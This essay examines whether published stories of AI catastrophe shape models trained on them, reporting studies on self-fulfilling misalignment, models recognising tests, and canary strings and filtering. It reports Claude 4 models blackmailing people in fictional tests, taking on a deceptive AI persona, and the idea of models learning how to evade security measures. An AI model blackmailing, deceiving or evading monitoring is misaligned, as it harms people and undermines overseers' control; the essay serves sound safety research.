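AI models may also read a published scenario without anyone asking them to, because developers train them on text from the internet. Some forum writers withhold ideas about AI catastrophe for this reason, and one suggested posting such stories only as compressed files or in a simple cipher. The worry is partly that a text could give a capable system an idea it would otherwise lack, and partly that training on many stories about misbehaving AI makes models behave the same way.

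The usual reply to the first claim is that any system able to overpower humanity could think of whatever a forum writer can. This reply is convincing for broad strategies. It is weaker for a system that is good at carrying out plans but bad at inventing them, and weaker still for facts that reasoning alone would not reveal, such as how a particular company monitors its models. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alek Westover of the research group Redwood Research argues that if models never read about security measures, they will have to work out how to evade those measures and are more likely to make mistakes that people notice.

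There is some evidence that models pick up such facts. In certain tests, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, said so more than 80% of the time. Redwood thought the likely cause was exposure to similar tests during training. This shows that a model can learn what a test looks like, but not that any model has taken a plan from a story. Scenario writers can reduce the risk by describing what a defence achieves and leaving out how it works, as they would for a human attacker.

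### Whether stories about bad AI make AI behave badly

The second claim is about how a model behaves rather than what it knows, so replying that capable systems would have the ideas anyway does not answer it. Researchers call the suspected effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to behave as an assistant and solve problems (post-training). If most of the AIs in the pretraining text are villains, the model may predict that an AI will act like one.

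Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Two of the models got extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. Another got text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The researchers then gave the models situations with one good and one bad choice, some of them drawn from *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second:

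| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good stories had a far larger effect than bad ones. Bad stories raised the rate of bad choices by only six points in familiar situations, to 51%, which is about chance, and did not raise it in others. After identical post-training, and when told to be helpful and harmless, the model given good stories still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

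These were small models answering two-option questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good stories, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither, then trained all three to reason. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. In realistic chats, the good and bad stories had similar effects, and both copies did as well as the third or better. When acting as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average.

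Anthropic found that good documents had a larger effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. It concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of chats and hadn't covered situations where the model acts by itself. The model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the test gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

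The Anthropic result supports the idea that pretraining text shapes behaviour where later training leaves a gap. It does not show how much harm the science fiction stories did, because the researchers added good documents without removing those stories. Anthropic and OpenAI may have got different results because Anthropic's documents explained the values behind good behaviour, while OpenAI used stories about particular choices.

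So far, the evidence gives an individual author little reason to keep quiet. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it took about 5.5 billion tokens of bad stories to move the result by six points. That is equivalent to more than 400,000 scenarios of 10,000 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens, each. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar argument, calling one more story a drop in the ocean. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion and wrote before these three studies, but the token counts support it on this point. Its view that post-training matters much more than pretraining looks weaker after Anthropic's findings.

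Texts about a specific, named model may be an exception. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of an earlier experiment on Claude. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour. An author can avoid this risk by inventing a name for the AI.

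### Keeping a scenario out of training data

A canary string is a unique series of characters that an author puts in a document so that AI developers can find the document and leave it out of training. Researchers introduced canary strings in 2022 to stop models from memorising the answers to BIG-bench, a set of tests. Others have since used them in texts they fear would teach models bad behaviour.

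A canary string works only if developers look for it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce the BIG-bench string, so at least some text containing it was in their training data. Google searches for the test questions themselves instead. A Google employee replied to the post that this catches copies without the string, which is a good argument for using the method on tests, but it won't exclude risk scenarios unless Google also has a list of them.

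Authors can also use a file on their website called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Anthropic says its crawler obeys such requests and does not enter password-protected pages, but some other crawlers ignore robots.txt. A password is more reliable, though it also keeps out most of the critics the author wants.

These measures protect only the copy they are applied to. A news article, a translation or a critic's summary will usually repeat the story without the string, on a site with its own rules for crawlers. Suppose 50 pages retell a scenario and 45 of them carry the string. A developer who filters out all 45 will still train on the other five. The more criticism a scenario attracts, the more pages there will be without the string.

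Developers can filter by subject instead, which catches many summaries and needs no help from authors. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed about 9% of the pretraining text. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples. Another option is to label stories as good or bad during training, so that the model can learn to recognise bad ones nobody labelled. Filtering could also make AI models less useful as reviewers, since a model that has never read about AI risk would be poor at criticising a scenario about it. Adding good examples avoids that problem and worked better than filtering in the experiment, even when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining. However, the models lost two to four points on tests of general ability.

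The payments example hardly needs these precautions, because its AI agents obey the people who misuse them. Anyone who writes a story like *AI 2027* can easily add a canary string, but should still publish only what would be acceptable if every developer ignored the string.
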